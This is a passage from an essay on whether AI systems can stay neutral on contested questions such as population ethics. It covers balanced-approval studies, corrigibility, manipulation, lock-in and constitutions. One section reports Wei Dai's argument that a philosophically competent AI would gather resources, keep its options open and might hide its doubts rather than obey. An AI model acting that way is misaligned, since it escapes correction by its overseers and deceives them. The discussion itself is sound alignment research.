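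She argues that values can influence which rule a scientist chooses. A scientist may prefer theories that agree with accepted ones because she is content with existing social arrangements, or prefer novel theories because older ones helped justify oppression. A rule can also carry values because of the society in which people use it. The researchers who tested the sleeping pill Ambien made the simple assumption that men and women needed the same dose, which treated men as the standard case. It took two decades to discover that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should have.

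Johnson also argues that someone has to decide how much error to accept. A system that recognises people 75% of the time may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to steer a car. An engineer could avoid this decision by having the system report only probabilities. Johnson replies that most systems also classify, and that her argument about rules of inference would still apply to the probabilities.

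Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks it is too quick to conclude that values settle a question because the data don't. Someone who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can put that belief into a prior simply to get the facts right. The designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits likewise assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image would be worth detecting in others. And if no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification, ethical values can't supply one either.

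Sterkenburg still accepts that engineers can't avoid judgments that go beyond the search for truth. The digit network's designers measured error by squared differences, partly because their training method needed a smooth function. The evidence didn't require this choice, but the choice isn't obviously a moral one. He leaves open whether practical convenience should count as the kind of value Johnson has in mind.

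His examples support a distinction that matters for neutrality. An assumption is unforced if logic and evidence would also have allowed a different one. It rests on a moral judgment if it was chosen because of a view about what is good, fair or owed to people. All the choices in the table are unforced.

| Choice | Does it rest on a moral judgment? |
|---|---|
| Measuring a digit reader's error by squared differences | No, if the reason is convenience |
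| Adopting the self-indication assumption | No, though it takes a side in a philosophical dispute |
| Treating anchoring as a mistake and not a taste | Not necessarily, but it requires a view of what is rational |
| Deciding how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect | Yes |
| Leaving possible people out of the planner's goals | Yes, if the reason is that they have no claims on anyone |

Johnson is right that learning systems need assumptions that the evidence doesn't force, but it doesn't follow that every such assumption rests on a moral judgment. An assumption with no moral basis can still favour a moral view. The planner's designer might choose a reference machine because it runs quickly, and find that it gives the addition view a higher prior probability than its rival. Her choice would be neutral between the two views in aim and justification, but not in effect. She could detect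 this bias by comparing the planner's decisions under several different priors, but if the two views predict the same observations, the planner will never correct it by learning.

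## Designs that leave contested questions to people

If evidence can't settle how to value future people, the designer could build a system that takes no view and leaves the question to people. When people ask such a system for its opinion, it could describe each side fairly. When they ask it to act, it could follow their instructions and let them correct it.

### Equal approval from both sides

Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an AI can be neutral and still change people's minds. Engineers could train a chatbot not to change minds by measuring how conversations shift people's opinions and penalising every shift, but the chatbot would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

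Stray proposes that an AI should answer a controversial question in a way that the same proportion of people on each side consider fair, and that this proportion should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. People can approve of an answer they disagree with if they think it represents their view fairly among others. Wikipedia's editors follow a similar policy when they describe disputes.

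In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray and his colleagues define the idea formally. Let *s₁*(*y*) and *s₂*(*y*) be the two sides' average approval of an answer *y*. Discard *y* if some other answer has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other. Then, from the answers that are left, choose the one with the smallest value of

|*s₁*(*y*) − *s₂*(*y*)|

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

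### A test with 7,434 people

Stray and his colleagues published a large test of this definition in May 2026. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, they took ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly partisan from Reddit. They collected eight AI answers to each question, 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a balanced one that had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement.

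Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it in seven ways, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues for five of the eight kinds of answer, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
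| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer and Grok's default have the same small gap, but both sides prefer the balanced one. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, while no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued their own case.

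These results are encouraging, but a score of 0.69 is slightly below 0.75, the score for plain agreement. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side. The researchers attribute such large drops to people who object to including the other side at all. Participants stated their positions before reading, and the researchers measured approval, so the results don't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

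### Who counts as a side

The researchers assumed that each issue had two main sides, and they concede that people may dispute who deserves to be included. They suggest drawing up the list of positions from data. If an answer has room for *k* positions and there are *n* people, a suitable method guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar enough opinions.

Suppose 5% of people believe it is wrong to create anyone, however happy. The method guarantees them a place only if the answer covers at least 20 positions, which would make it very long. Someone also has to choose *k* and decide how similar opinions must be. The method represents people in proportion to their numbers and ignores the quality of their arguments. This approach suits questions about taxes better than questions that most people have never considered.

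Possible people can't fill in a survey. This is a bigger problem for designs that add up preferences than for designs that give balanced answers, because living supporters of the addition view count as a side and can judge whether an answer presents the case for the forty billion newcomers fairly.

Stray and his colleagues also consider giving extra weight to the less powerful side. They decide against it as a general rule, partly because people often disagree about which side has more power. To avoid an infinite regress, they start from a "symmetry prior", which treats the sides equally. This is a sensible place to stop, but someone who cares about past injustice might reject that assumption.

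### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be completely neutral. They point out that neutrality favours values such as tolerance, that moderate views are also a political position, and that doing nothing helps the stronger side. It is hard to check whether a system is neutral because nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or an answer's consequences. Training data and human raters also introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still give some biased answers.

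These arguments differ in strength. The argument about moderate views counts against splitting the difference between two sides, but a balanced answer can describe both sides without recommending a midpoint. Doubts about intentions make neutrality hard to verify, but it could still be possible. The argument about doing nothing is the most serious for the designer because it applies even to a system that never expresses a view.

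Fisher and colleagues still think approximate neutrality is worth pursuing, and they describe eight techniques. The table applies each one to the question of whether to create forty billion more people and lists the main drawbacks they identify.

| Technique | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system won't answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as the current population | Clarity, user control |
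| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and says which way the answer leans | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every kind of user much the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their view | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the system's overall leaning | Safety, fairness |
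| Neutrality through diversity | Users can consult many systems with different views | Safety, clarity |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are almost opposites, though both treat users equally in some sense. A designer who wants to approximate neutrality therefore has to decide which kind of equality she cares about.

### Leaving the philosophy until later

The thousand-year planner can describe each side's view, but it can carry out only one plan. For decisions about action, the designer might make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal and giving it no moral values, though he also calls the approach extremely dangerous.

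The best argument for this design is that it lets people settle the philosophy later. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this idea in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He thought researchers should treat controlling AI and improving philosophy as separate problems. He disagreed with those who had argued that people must answer many philosophical questions before they build advanced AI, because building it would lock in the answers. He accepted that ignorance would do harm in the meantime, such as by causing mistakes in weighing haste against the risk of extinction. But he tentatively expected the harm to be modest over the next "subjective century", presumably meaning a century's worth of experience, however quickly it passes.

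Christiano also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view, as he understood it from one conversation. On this view, an AI should learn how people want to deliberate about morality and then deliberate that way, instead of directly learning complicated values about population ethics. The planner's designer would then need to build in very little about future people.

Wei Dai had argued earlier in the same discussion that AI will probably speed up the work people understand best mathematically, such as proving theorems, before it speeds up moral philosophy. People don't know how to recognise a correct answer in moral philosophy, so it is hard to train a machine to find one. If Wei Dai is right, technology could force people to decide about the forty billion before they understand the question any better. Christiano was more optimistic. He thought Wei Dai overestimated the difference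 between the two kinds of work, but he wasn't confident about this.

### The values in an obedient system

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human morality. His own design still needs five values, in this order of importance:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch available
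3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task well

Suppose these values have weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The system scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so it would lose 20 points by acting. It could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task, or 19 in total, so it waits.

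None of the five values concerns population, so the design is neutral between the two views in that respect. But someone who thinks honesty matters more than obedience could object to the order of the values. The design also penalises the system for changing its list of values or for getting people to change it.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible system can leave people worse off on average, and a system that resists correction can leave them better off. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume, among other things, that the overseer switches the system off whenever its action is worse than stopping. Suppose the planner proposes the large plan, and stopping it would result in the small one. The overseer should then press the switch on the person-affecting view but not on the addition view. Judging whether the overseer meets Nayebi's condition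 therefore requires taking a side on population ethics.

### Which instruction to follow

Even with a single overseer, instructions given at different times may conflict. In an example from *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, someone tells an AI on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. Nearly everyone would want it to buy oranges, but the reason is not obvious. People often know more on Tuesday than they did on Monday, but sometimes they have forgotten something important. If the AI tries to work out what the person really wants, it may eventually trust its own estimate and stop listening to instructions.

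Some rules clearly make correction too difficult. If an AI gave equal weight to every instruction, someone who had asked for apples 364 times would have to ask for oranges 365 times to change the order. But an AI that waited a day before acting on new instructions would still be correctable. The essay concludes that a later instruction must eventually override an earlier one, but that corrigibility doesn't determine how soon.

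The length of the planner's delay could settle the question of population. Suppose a world assembly votes for the large plan, and a newly elected assembly votes to cancel it a year later. If the planner starts at once, some of the additional people may already exist by the second vote. If every instruction has a two-year waiting period during which people can cancel it, the planner never starts. A long waiting period therefore favours the small plan, because people have more time to call off an expansion before it begins.

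### Influence without lies

A corrigible AI should not manipulate people into giving the instructions it wants. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) considers what this means for a valet whose employer, an elderly billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but doesn't have time to look through them all. The valet could influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, which would clearly be manipulative. Showing him a representative selection would be better.

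But suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to choose as he would have done in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. The valet could follow the billionaire's current preferences, his actual past preferences, or the ones he thinks he had. Or suppose the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, moving stories or measurable results. All of these fit the billionaire's vague values, but they could lead him to different charities. Armstrong concludes that a strong form of corrigibility requires knowing what people really value, and that this corrigibility adds little once you know their values.

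Christiano answered that manipulation depends on what the AI is trying to do. If he asked his AI the purpose of a conversation and it admitted it was trying to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop. To continue, it would have to disobey him or invent a web of lies, which further questions would probably expose. Armstrong objected that a system can mislead people with true answers. For example, the valet could reply that he was helping his employer write the will as well as possible.

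Wei Dai suggested a case in which an AI with no hidden purpose offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view, but overrates certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly. The user asks many questions, notices nothing wrong, and ends up convinced of something false. If the AI is supposed to obey the user as they are now, it has no reason to restore their earlier opinion. Christiano agreed that it should obey the current user. He said his aim was for people to be no worse off than if they had reflected without AI, not to prevent all moral mistakes.

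That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't make the AI's influence neutral. An assistant could help the world assembly by listing the arguments about population, the objections to them, the replies to those objections, and so on. If each point had three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 replies, so the assistant would have to choose which ones to show. Favoring arguments from simple principles would probably lead more people to the addition view than favoring examples about particular lives.

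### Can a good philosopher be fully obedient?

Wei Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that an AI which understood philosophy well would have doubts about obeying anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers have not settled metaethics, which studies the nature of values, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it.
2. On some plausible positions, an AI should not always do what people intend. For example, there may be objective moral truths that conflict with people's wishes, or an AI's real values may be the ones it would reach through its own reflection.
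3. An AI that takes these positions seriously can't be sure that it ought to follow human intentions.

He expects such an AI to gather resources and keep its options open until it has solved moral philosophy, as he thinks a competent person should. Training it to obey without reservation might therefore damage its reasoning. It might conclude that there are no objective moral truths, because that view fits most easily with obedience, or it might learn to hide its doubts. A design meant to leave metaethics to people would then favour one side of it.

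An AI might carry out instructions it has doubts about because it values its role, as civil servants do with policies they doubt. Whether it would depends largely on how it handles uncertainty. If the planner compared expected total welfare, even a small weight on the addition view would make it prefer the large plan when it had been told to carry out the small one.

In a comment on *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, one reader suggested dividing the work among several AI systems. Some would research philosophy without seeing themselves as agents, others would plan on behalf of people, and others would be tools that just followed instructions. The reader wasn't sure this would remove the conflict. It probably would for the tools, because Wei Dai's argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives. But the research systems could still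 influence what people believed, and therefore what they told the tools to do.

An AI might be quite safe without full obedience if it says when it isn't sure it should follow an instruction, and then does nothing drastic. But people who want to decide questions about population themselves would lose some control, because the AI's doubts would determine which of their decisions it carried out.

A designer could instead tell the AI to follow objective morality if it exists and human wishes if it doesn't. This instruction still takes a side, because it assumes there is a fact about whether objective morality exists. It also allows the AI to overrule people who would rather follow their own values whether or not objective morality exists.

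### Declining to answer is not the same as having no effect

Suppose the world assembly is about to vote on the small plan and the large plan, and only 45% of its members favour the large one. They ask an assistant for advice. If it refuses to discuss population ethics, nobody changes their mind and the small plan wins. If it gives a balanced answer, some members think seriously about the newcomers' lives for the first time, and the large plan wins with 55% support. The assistant recommends neither plan and would carry out whichever won, but its choice between refusing and giving a balanced answer determines the result.

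Stray would not count the change of mind as evidence of bias if good arguments caused it, and most people would probably rather vote with more information than less. Helping people make informed decisions is a good reason to prefer the balanced answer, even though that answer can still change how they vote.

Evasive answers can also influence people. Fisher and colleagues describe a chatbot that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that the current share is 30%, which some people may take as an endorsement of that share. If the assembly asked how many people there should be and the assistant replied that there are ten billion, some members might think it was defending the small plan.

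*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* also warns that a system may be biased overall if it refuses only some political questions. The assistant might refuse to say whether creating happy people is good, because philosophers disagree about it, but calculate that expansion would lower existing people's welfare from 80 to 78. Every answer would be accurate, but the assembly would hear about the large plan's drawbacks and not its possible benefits.

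## Whether a fixed procedure is safer than a fixed answer

A planner that leaves population ethics to a world assembly still follows rules about who votes and when. Its designer has to fix something, but she can choose between an object-level commitment, such as the addition view, and a meta-level commitment, such as a rule for holding debates and votes. William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, has argued since 2022 that fixing a procedure is usually safer than fixing an answer.

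### Why a procedure might be safer

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two kinds of mistake. An AI with a slightly wrong way of forming moral views might correct itself and eventually reach the right view, but one that starts with a slightly wrong moral view would probably try to preserve it. A Gödel machine that maximises total welfare would protect the addition view in this way, whereas a planner that rebuilds itself like Neurath's ship could lose a misplaced trust in simple principles.

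How much this helps depends on how good the procedure is. Let *a* be the designer's confidence in the answer she would otherwise fix, and let *s* be the chance that her procedure is sound. A sound procedure reaches the right answer with probability *g*, and a faulty one with probability *f*. Fixing the procedure gives her a better chance of the right answer if

*sg* + (1 − *s*)*f* > *a*

Suppose *g* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.3. If she is 60% confident in the addition view, she should prefer the procedure when she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be sound. If she is 75% confident in the addition view, the procedure has to be more than 90% likely to be sound. (Someone who denies that population ethics has a right answer could read the formula as being about acceptable answers.)

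People who disagree about the answer may still agree on a procedure. Supporters of the two views of population can't both get the plan they want, but they might both accept ten years of debate followed by a vote. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, both will prefer the vote to a coin toss. At least one side is too optimistic, so the losing side may be reluctant to keep the agreement after the vote.

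Such an agreement could make AI development less dangerous. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill's argument that people would feel less pressure to get to powerful AI first if they knew nobody could use it to lock in their own values. They would then have less reason to skimp on safety or resort to military force.

A designer needs to know less in advance to choose a procedure than to choose an answer. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who head for higher ground before they know where they want to go. He calls a state of society "viatopia" if it is on track for an excellent future, whatever that future turns out to be. He prefers this aim to designing a utopia, because past utopias now look dreadful. He also prefers it to solving urgent problems one by one, because that approach gives no way to decide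 whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time.

His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe, all of which supporters of both views of population could want. The list also includes debates organised so that better arguments win over time. This is harder to agree on because the two sides disagree about which arguments are better.

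MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI systems that follow open-ended moral procedures, because companies want predictable judgments and want to avoid political controversy. Like Wei Dai, he sees a possible conflict between moral reflection and corrigibility.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's list for viatopia includes enough stability that people can't easily overturn its structures. This seems odd, since he considers lock-in a major danger. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he had already described a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A Happier World, a video series based partly on the book, suggests locking in values such as reason, reflection and empathy, and readily accepts the paradox.

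The paradox isn't a contradiction, because a designer can lock in one rule to stop somebody from locking in everything else. For example, a planner could permanently refuse to help any assembly abolish later elections, while leaving every question about population open. But the designer would need to show that the lock-in she prevents would be worse than the one she causes, and reasonably likely without her rule.

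*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI with general human-level abilities would make extreme lock-in technically possible, because it could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and run institutions that pursued them for at least millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

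Readers who commented on Schliesser's post were more sceptical. One asked why anyone should believe that values which can still change today will soon become fixed for millions of years. If they are right, the designer has less reason to lock in a procedure as a precaution. She would also do less harm by trying, since her procedure probably wouldn't last either.

Leaving everything open may also lead to lock-in. Forethought warns that without agreed rules for dividing resources in space, the first country or company to seize those resources may keep them indefinitely. In the planner's world, people who wanted more territory could start expanding while everyone else was still discussing whether to create forty billion more people.

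Even a minimal rule that protects openness takes a side. Stein points out in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that openness and flexibility are often controversial values, and that future generations may regret having them. He still considers MacAskill's approach the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

MacAskill writes that if some values will be locked in anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory ones. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and cautious views too. He adds that neither living people nor future ones have authorised MacAskill's movement to legislate for humanity. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks that people's basic interest lies in not being forced to take part in what they find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose their own ends.

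This suggests a different procedure for the planner. A community that considers creating people wrong may not want to debate the question every decade, and may care more about not having to pay for an expansion. An exemption from paying would meet that concern better than taking part in the debate. But it would not satisfy people who think nobody should create the forty billion.

### Faults that spread to later answers

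A wrong answer about population may leave a planner's other decisions intact, but a faulty procedure can spoil its answers to every question. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a striking example. The paper models *N* agents who update their beliefs about some quantity by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, while also trusting one another's beliefs. Two numbers, *λ₁* and *λ₂*, measure how much the human and AI agents trust each other. The outcome depends on whether

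(*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂*

is above or below 1. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0 they still tended towards the truth, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1 the group settled on a false value in all 15 simulations.

With 101 agents, mutual trust of 0.095 gives about 0.9 and mutual trust of 0.105 gives about 1.1. It would be hard to tell by inspecting the two sets of agents that one would learn the truth and the other never would. Agents that defer too much to one another treat their own opinions, repeated back to them, as new evidence, so their agreement is no sign that the procedure works.

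People may also leave a fault in place after they notice it. Forethought observes that most democracies still use first-past-the-post voting, although decades of research have suggested better methods. MacAskill attributes this to resistance from those who would lose power under a new voting rule. New Zealand's voters overcame such resistance and dropped first-past-the-post, but only after the country had used it for most of the twentieth century.

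A procedure can also build in an answer that nobody wrote down. Suppose the planner may create new people only if all ten billion living people agree. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 22,000. The rule mentions neither view of population, yet it makes the small plan almost certain. If expansion is already under way and people need unanimous agreement to stop it, the same rule makes the large plan almost certain, because requiring unanimity for change favors whatever is already happening.

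### Answers that are surer than any procedure

Few people would trust any procedure more than they trust the judgment that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Suppose a designer is 99.99% sure of this, and has a procedure that gives the right verdict on moral questions 95% of the time. If the procedure approves of torture for fun, then by Bayes' rule she should still be 99.8% sure that such torture is wrong, and conclude that the procedure has made a mistake. The procedure is much more useful on open questions. If it approves of something she considered equally likely to be right or wrong, she should become 95% sure that it is right.

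The earlier formula gives the same result. When *a* is 0.9999 and even a sound procedure is right only 80% of the time, no value of *s* makes it better to fix the procedure than the answer. People can also use an answer this secure to test procedures, and they normally do. Most people who read a proof that torture for fun is permissible would look for the error in it instead of accepting its conclusion.

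Carlsmith raises a related question about individuals. Someone may want a colleague to suffer and also wish not to want this. Philosophers who idealize people's values usually let the second desire overrule the first, but a desire doesn't obviously have more authority because it is about another desire. Likewise, a preference for consistency could be one value among many, with no special authority to eliminate the values that conflict with it.

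When a designer's attitude to a procedure conflicts with her judgment about a particular case, she should compare how reliable the two are, since the attitude to the procedure doesn't deserve priority just because it is more general. It is often more reliable, because people tend to form such attitudes when they are calmer and less tempted by the case at hand. This explains why the wish to be rid of a cruel desire seems to deserve more weight than the desire. But sometimes the particular judgment is more reliable. A person may have adopted a theory of debate after reading one persuasive article, but confirmed her view of cruelty in hundreds of encounters.

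### A model of how far an error travels

A simple statistical model makes part of the dispute precise. Suppose the planner wants to estimate *θ*, the average amount of welfare that living people would give up to create the newcomers. It has one observation, *x*, which is normally distributed around *θ* with variance 1. The designer also has to fix a constant, *c*, which she can place at different levels:

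- One level above *θ*, she assumes that *θ* is normally distributed around *c* with variance 1.
- Two levels above, she assumes that *θ* is distributed in this way around an unknown number *μ*, and *μ* around *c*.
- Three levels above, she puts another unknown number between *μ* and *c*.

Fixing *c* one level above *θ* is like fixing a provisional answer, while fixing it higher up is like fixing a rule for reaching answers. If the constant is *k* levels above *θ*, then before the planner sees *x*, it considers *θ* to have a variance of *k* around *c*. After it sees *x*, its best estimate is

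(*c* + *kx*) / (*k* + 1)

If *c* is too high by 1, the estimate is too high by 1/(*k* + 1). The last column of the table is 1 divided by the variance of *x* around *c*, which measures how informative *x* is about *c*.

| Position of the constant | Error in the estimate, with one observation | Error in the estimate, with no observation | Information about the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level above *θ* | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
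| Two levels above | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Three levels above | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

An error further from the evidence does less damage, as the defenders of procedures hope, but it is also harder to detect, as their critics fear. A planner with unlimited observations of *θ* would know its value exactly, but its uncertainty about a constant three levels up would still have a variance of 3. It could get this question right and then carry an undetected error in that constant over to a question with less evidence.

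The pattern is more general than this example. In *Information about Hyperparameters in Hierarchical Models* (1981), the statisticians Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot showed that, by several measures, data provide less information about quantities at higher levels of a hierarchical model, because the data bear on each level only through the levels below it.

The third column matters most for contested questions. No survey can measure how much the newcomers' welfare ought to count, only what living people would give up for them. Suppose *θ* is now how much that welfare ought to count, which is 0 on the person-affecting view and 1 on the addition view. An error of 1 in *c* is then as large as the whole disagreement, and without an observation the full error reaches the estimate, whichever level the designer chose. Even a quarter of that error would far exceed the 1/120 needed to make the planner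 favor the large plan.

The advantage of a higher level also depends on how loosely the levels are connected. If each level has a variance of 0.01 around the one above, an error of 1 three levels up still shifts the estimate by 0.97 after one observation of the usual kind. Similarly, fixing a procedure that leaves almost no room for judgment more or less fixes the answer.

A constant at a high level may also affect many questions at once. Suppose *c* is three levels above each of a hundred separate quantities, and the planner has one observation of each quantity. An error of 1 in *c* shifts every estimate by 1/4, for a total of 25, while the same error in a constant one level above a single quantity shifts one estimate by 1/2. But the hundred observations together would locate *c* to within about 0.2, so an error of 1 would be fairly obvious to anyone who checked. The worst case for a designer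 is applying a procedure to many questions whose answers are unknown without having tested it on any whose answers are known.

### Optimizers that adjust optimizers

In an older example from machine learning, moving human choices to a higher level did help. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that reduces its error. They have to choose the size of each step. If the steps are too small, the network hardly learns, and if they are too large, it keeps overshooting.

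Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, which appeared in its final form in 2022, let the program learn the step size by the same method. Let *w* be a weight, *α* the step size and *κ* a second step size that controls changes to the first. At each step the program makes two changes:

new *α* = *α* − *κ* × (slope of the error with respect to *α*)

new *w* = *w* − new *α* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

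In effect, *α* grows when two successive changes to the weights point in roughly the same direction and shrinks when they point in opposite directions. The engineer now has to choose *κ*, but the program can learn *κ* too, using another step size at a third level, and so on.

The researchers tested this on recognising handwritten digits, with a small network that saw the training data once. The network reached 77.5% accuracy with a fixed step size of 0.01, and 88.4% when a second level adjusted the step size from the same starting point. They then built taller towers in which every level started with the same step size. Each extra level let them start with a value roughly ten times smaller and still get good results, until the benefit levelled off after five or six levels. The towers did not correct step sizes that started too large, and all performed badly when the starting value was above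 100.

Chandra and colleagues connect a related use of their method to the higher-level constants in statistical models. Both cases give some support to the hope that higher-level choices matter less. But the planner has no measure for population ethics like the one that makes the tower work. The program can measure its error on the digits at every step, and every level of the tower adjusts itself to reduce that error. The researchers chose this measure and never changed it.

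Chandra and colleagues suspect that large steps are hard to recover from because they change the weights so much that the program can no longer detect which changes helped. A planner that rewrote its whole procedure after every debate might have a similar problem. This is a reason to begin with small revisions, though one experiment on digits is weak evidence about institutions.

### What happened to constitutions

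Constitutions are the longest record of attempts to fix procedures for people not yet born. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated an average lifespan of 19 years, and only half lasted more than nine. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups took part in making them, and if they were more detailed.

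The result about amendment supports leaving room for revision. When people can't adapt a constitution to new conditions, they may replace it. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, and Rhode Island alone blocked a tax on imports in 1782. In 1787 a convention disregarded that rule and proposed a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it.

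The result about detail fits less well with fixing only procedures, because detailed constitutions contain more answers as well as more rules. One possible explanation is that groups support a constitution more firmly when it contains specific promises to them. Supporters of the person-affecting view might likewise accept a revisable procedure more readily if it guaranteed living people a minimum level of welfare.

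These findings are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier both to amend their constitutions and to keep them. Ginsburg and Melton also reported in 2015 that written amendment rules explained much less about how often countries amended their constitutions than each country's familiarity with amendment did. A designer who copied a successful amendment rule might therefore fail to copy what made it work.

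Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in about 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, and in more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. The German constitution of 1949 protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from amendment. Its drafters had seen the Reichstag give Hitler's government the power to make laws in 1933. That vote met the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, after the government had kept the Communist deputies out.

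But people have also used unamendable clauses to protect terrible answers. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments from giving Congress power over slavery in the states, though too few states ratified it. Unamendable clauses also don't always last. The constitution of Honduras made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable, but the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won another term two years later.

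Constitutions and AI planners are most alike in why their rules need revising, since conditions will change during the planner's thousand years just as they do for countries. They differ in enforcement. Officials interpret constitutions, lose interest in them and eventually die, and a determined population can start again, as the Americans did in 1787. Finnveden and colleagues expect that advanced AI could preserve and enforce the original rules exactly, which would remove these ways of escaping them. An unamendable clause could therefore be far more dangerous in a planner than in a constitution. A constitution or planner can also last a long time without its answers being right.

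### Fixed prohibitions around a revisable procedure

The German constitution combines a few fixed answers with a procedure for changing most of the rest. A designer could likewise have the planner always refuse to torture anyone for fun, but leave questions about population to an assembly that can revise its own voting rule. The formula for comparing answers with procedures suggests that she should fix the answers in which she has more confidence than even a sound procedure could give her. The rule against torture for fun meets that standard, but neither view of population does.

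She could add a ban on plans that both sides reject, such as the disastrous plan, which leaves everyone at a welfare level of 10. Neither side would lose anything it wants. The best argument for combining the two kinds of commitment is that the ban would also limit the damage if the assembly's procedure turned out to be faulty.

The wording of a prohibition can decide more than the designer intends. "Never lower the welfare of living people" sounds like a basic protection, but it would permanently settle the question in favour of the small plan, because the large plan, the compromise and the thrifty expansion all lower that welfare slightly.

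*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar risk in language models. Developers can deliberately consolidate a model's character, for example as a harmless and helpful assistant. This may make the model more predictable and harder to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. However, any loopholes or brittle rules in that character can also become fixed and difficult to remove.

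The designer could make the bans very hard to change instead of impossible, for instance by requiring nine tenths of voters in three elections held a generation apart. This would let people repair a badly worded ban, but it would also let a patient majority remove a good one, so the designer has to judge which is more likely. A bad repeal seems the greater danger for a ban on torture for fun, but bad wording is probably the greater danger for a ban that mentions "welfare" or "living people", which philosophers may come to understand better.

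### Expiry dates

A designer can also make a commitment lapse unless people renew it. Forethought recommends this for major new laws and institutions, especially where nobody yet knows enough to choose well, as with the rights of AI systems and the use of space. The term could be a fixed number of years, such as 20. It could instead end once computers have done a set amount of work, in case AI greatly speeds up events.

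Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar to James Madison in 1789, writing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which happens to be the average lifespan Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later estimated for constitutions. Madison replied that regular expiry would weaken respect for government and make property insecure as each deadline approached.

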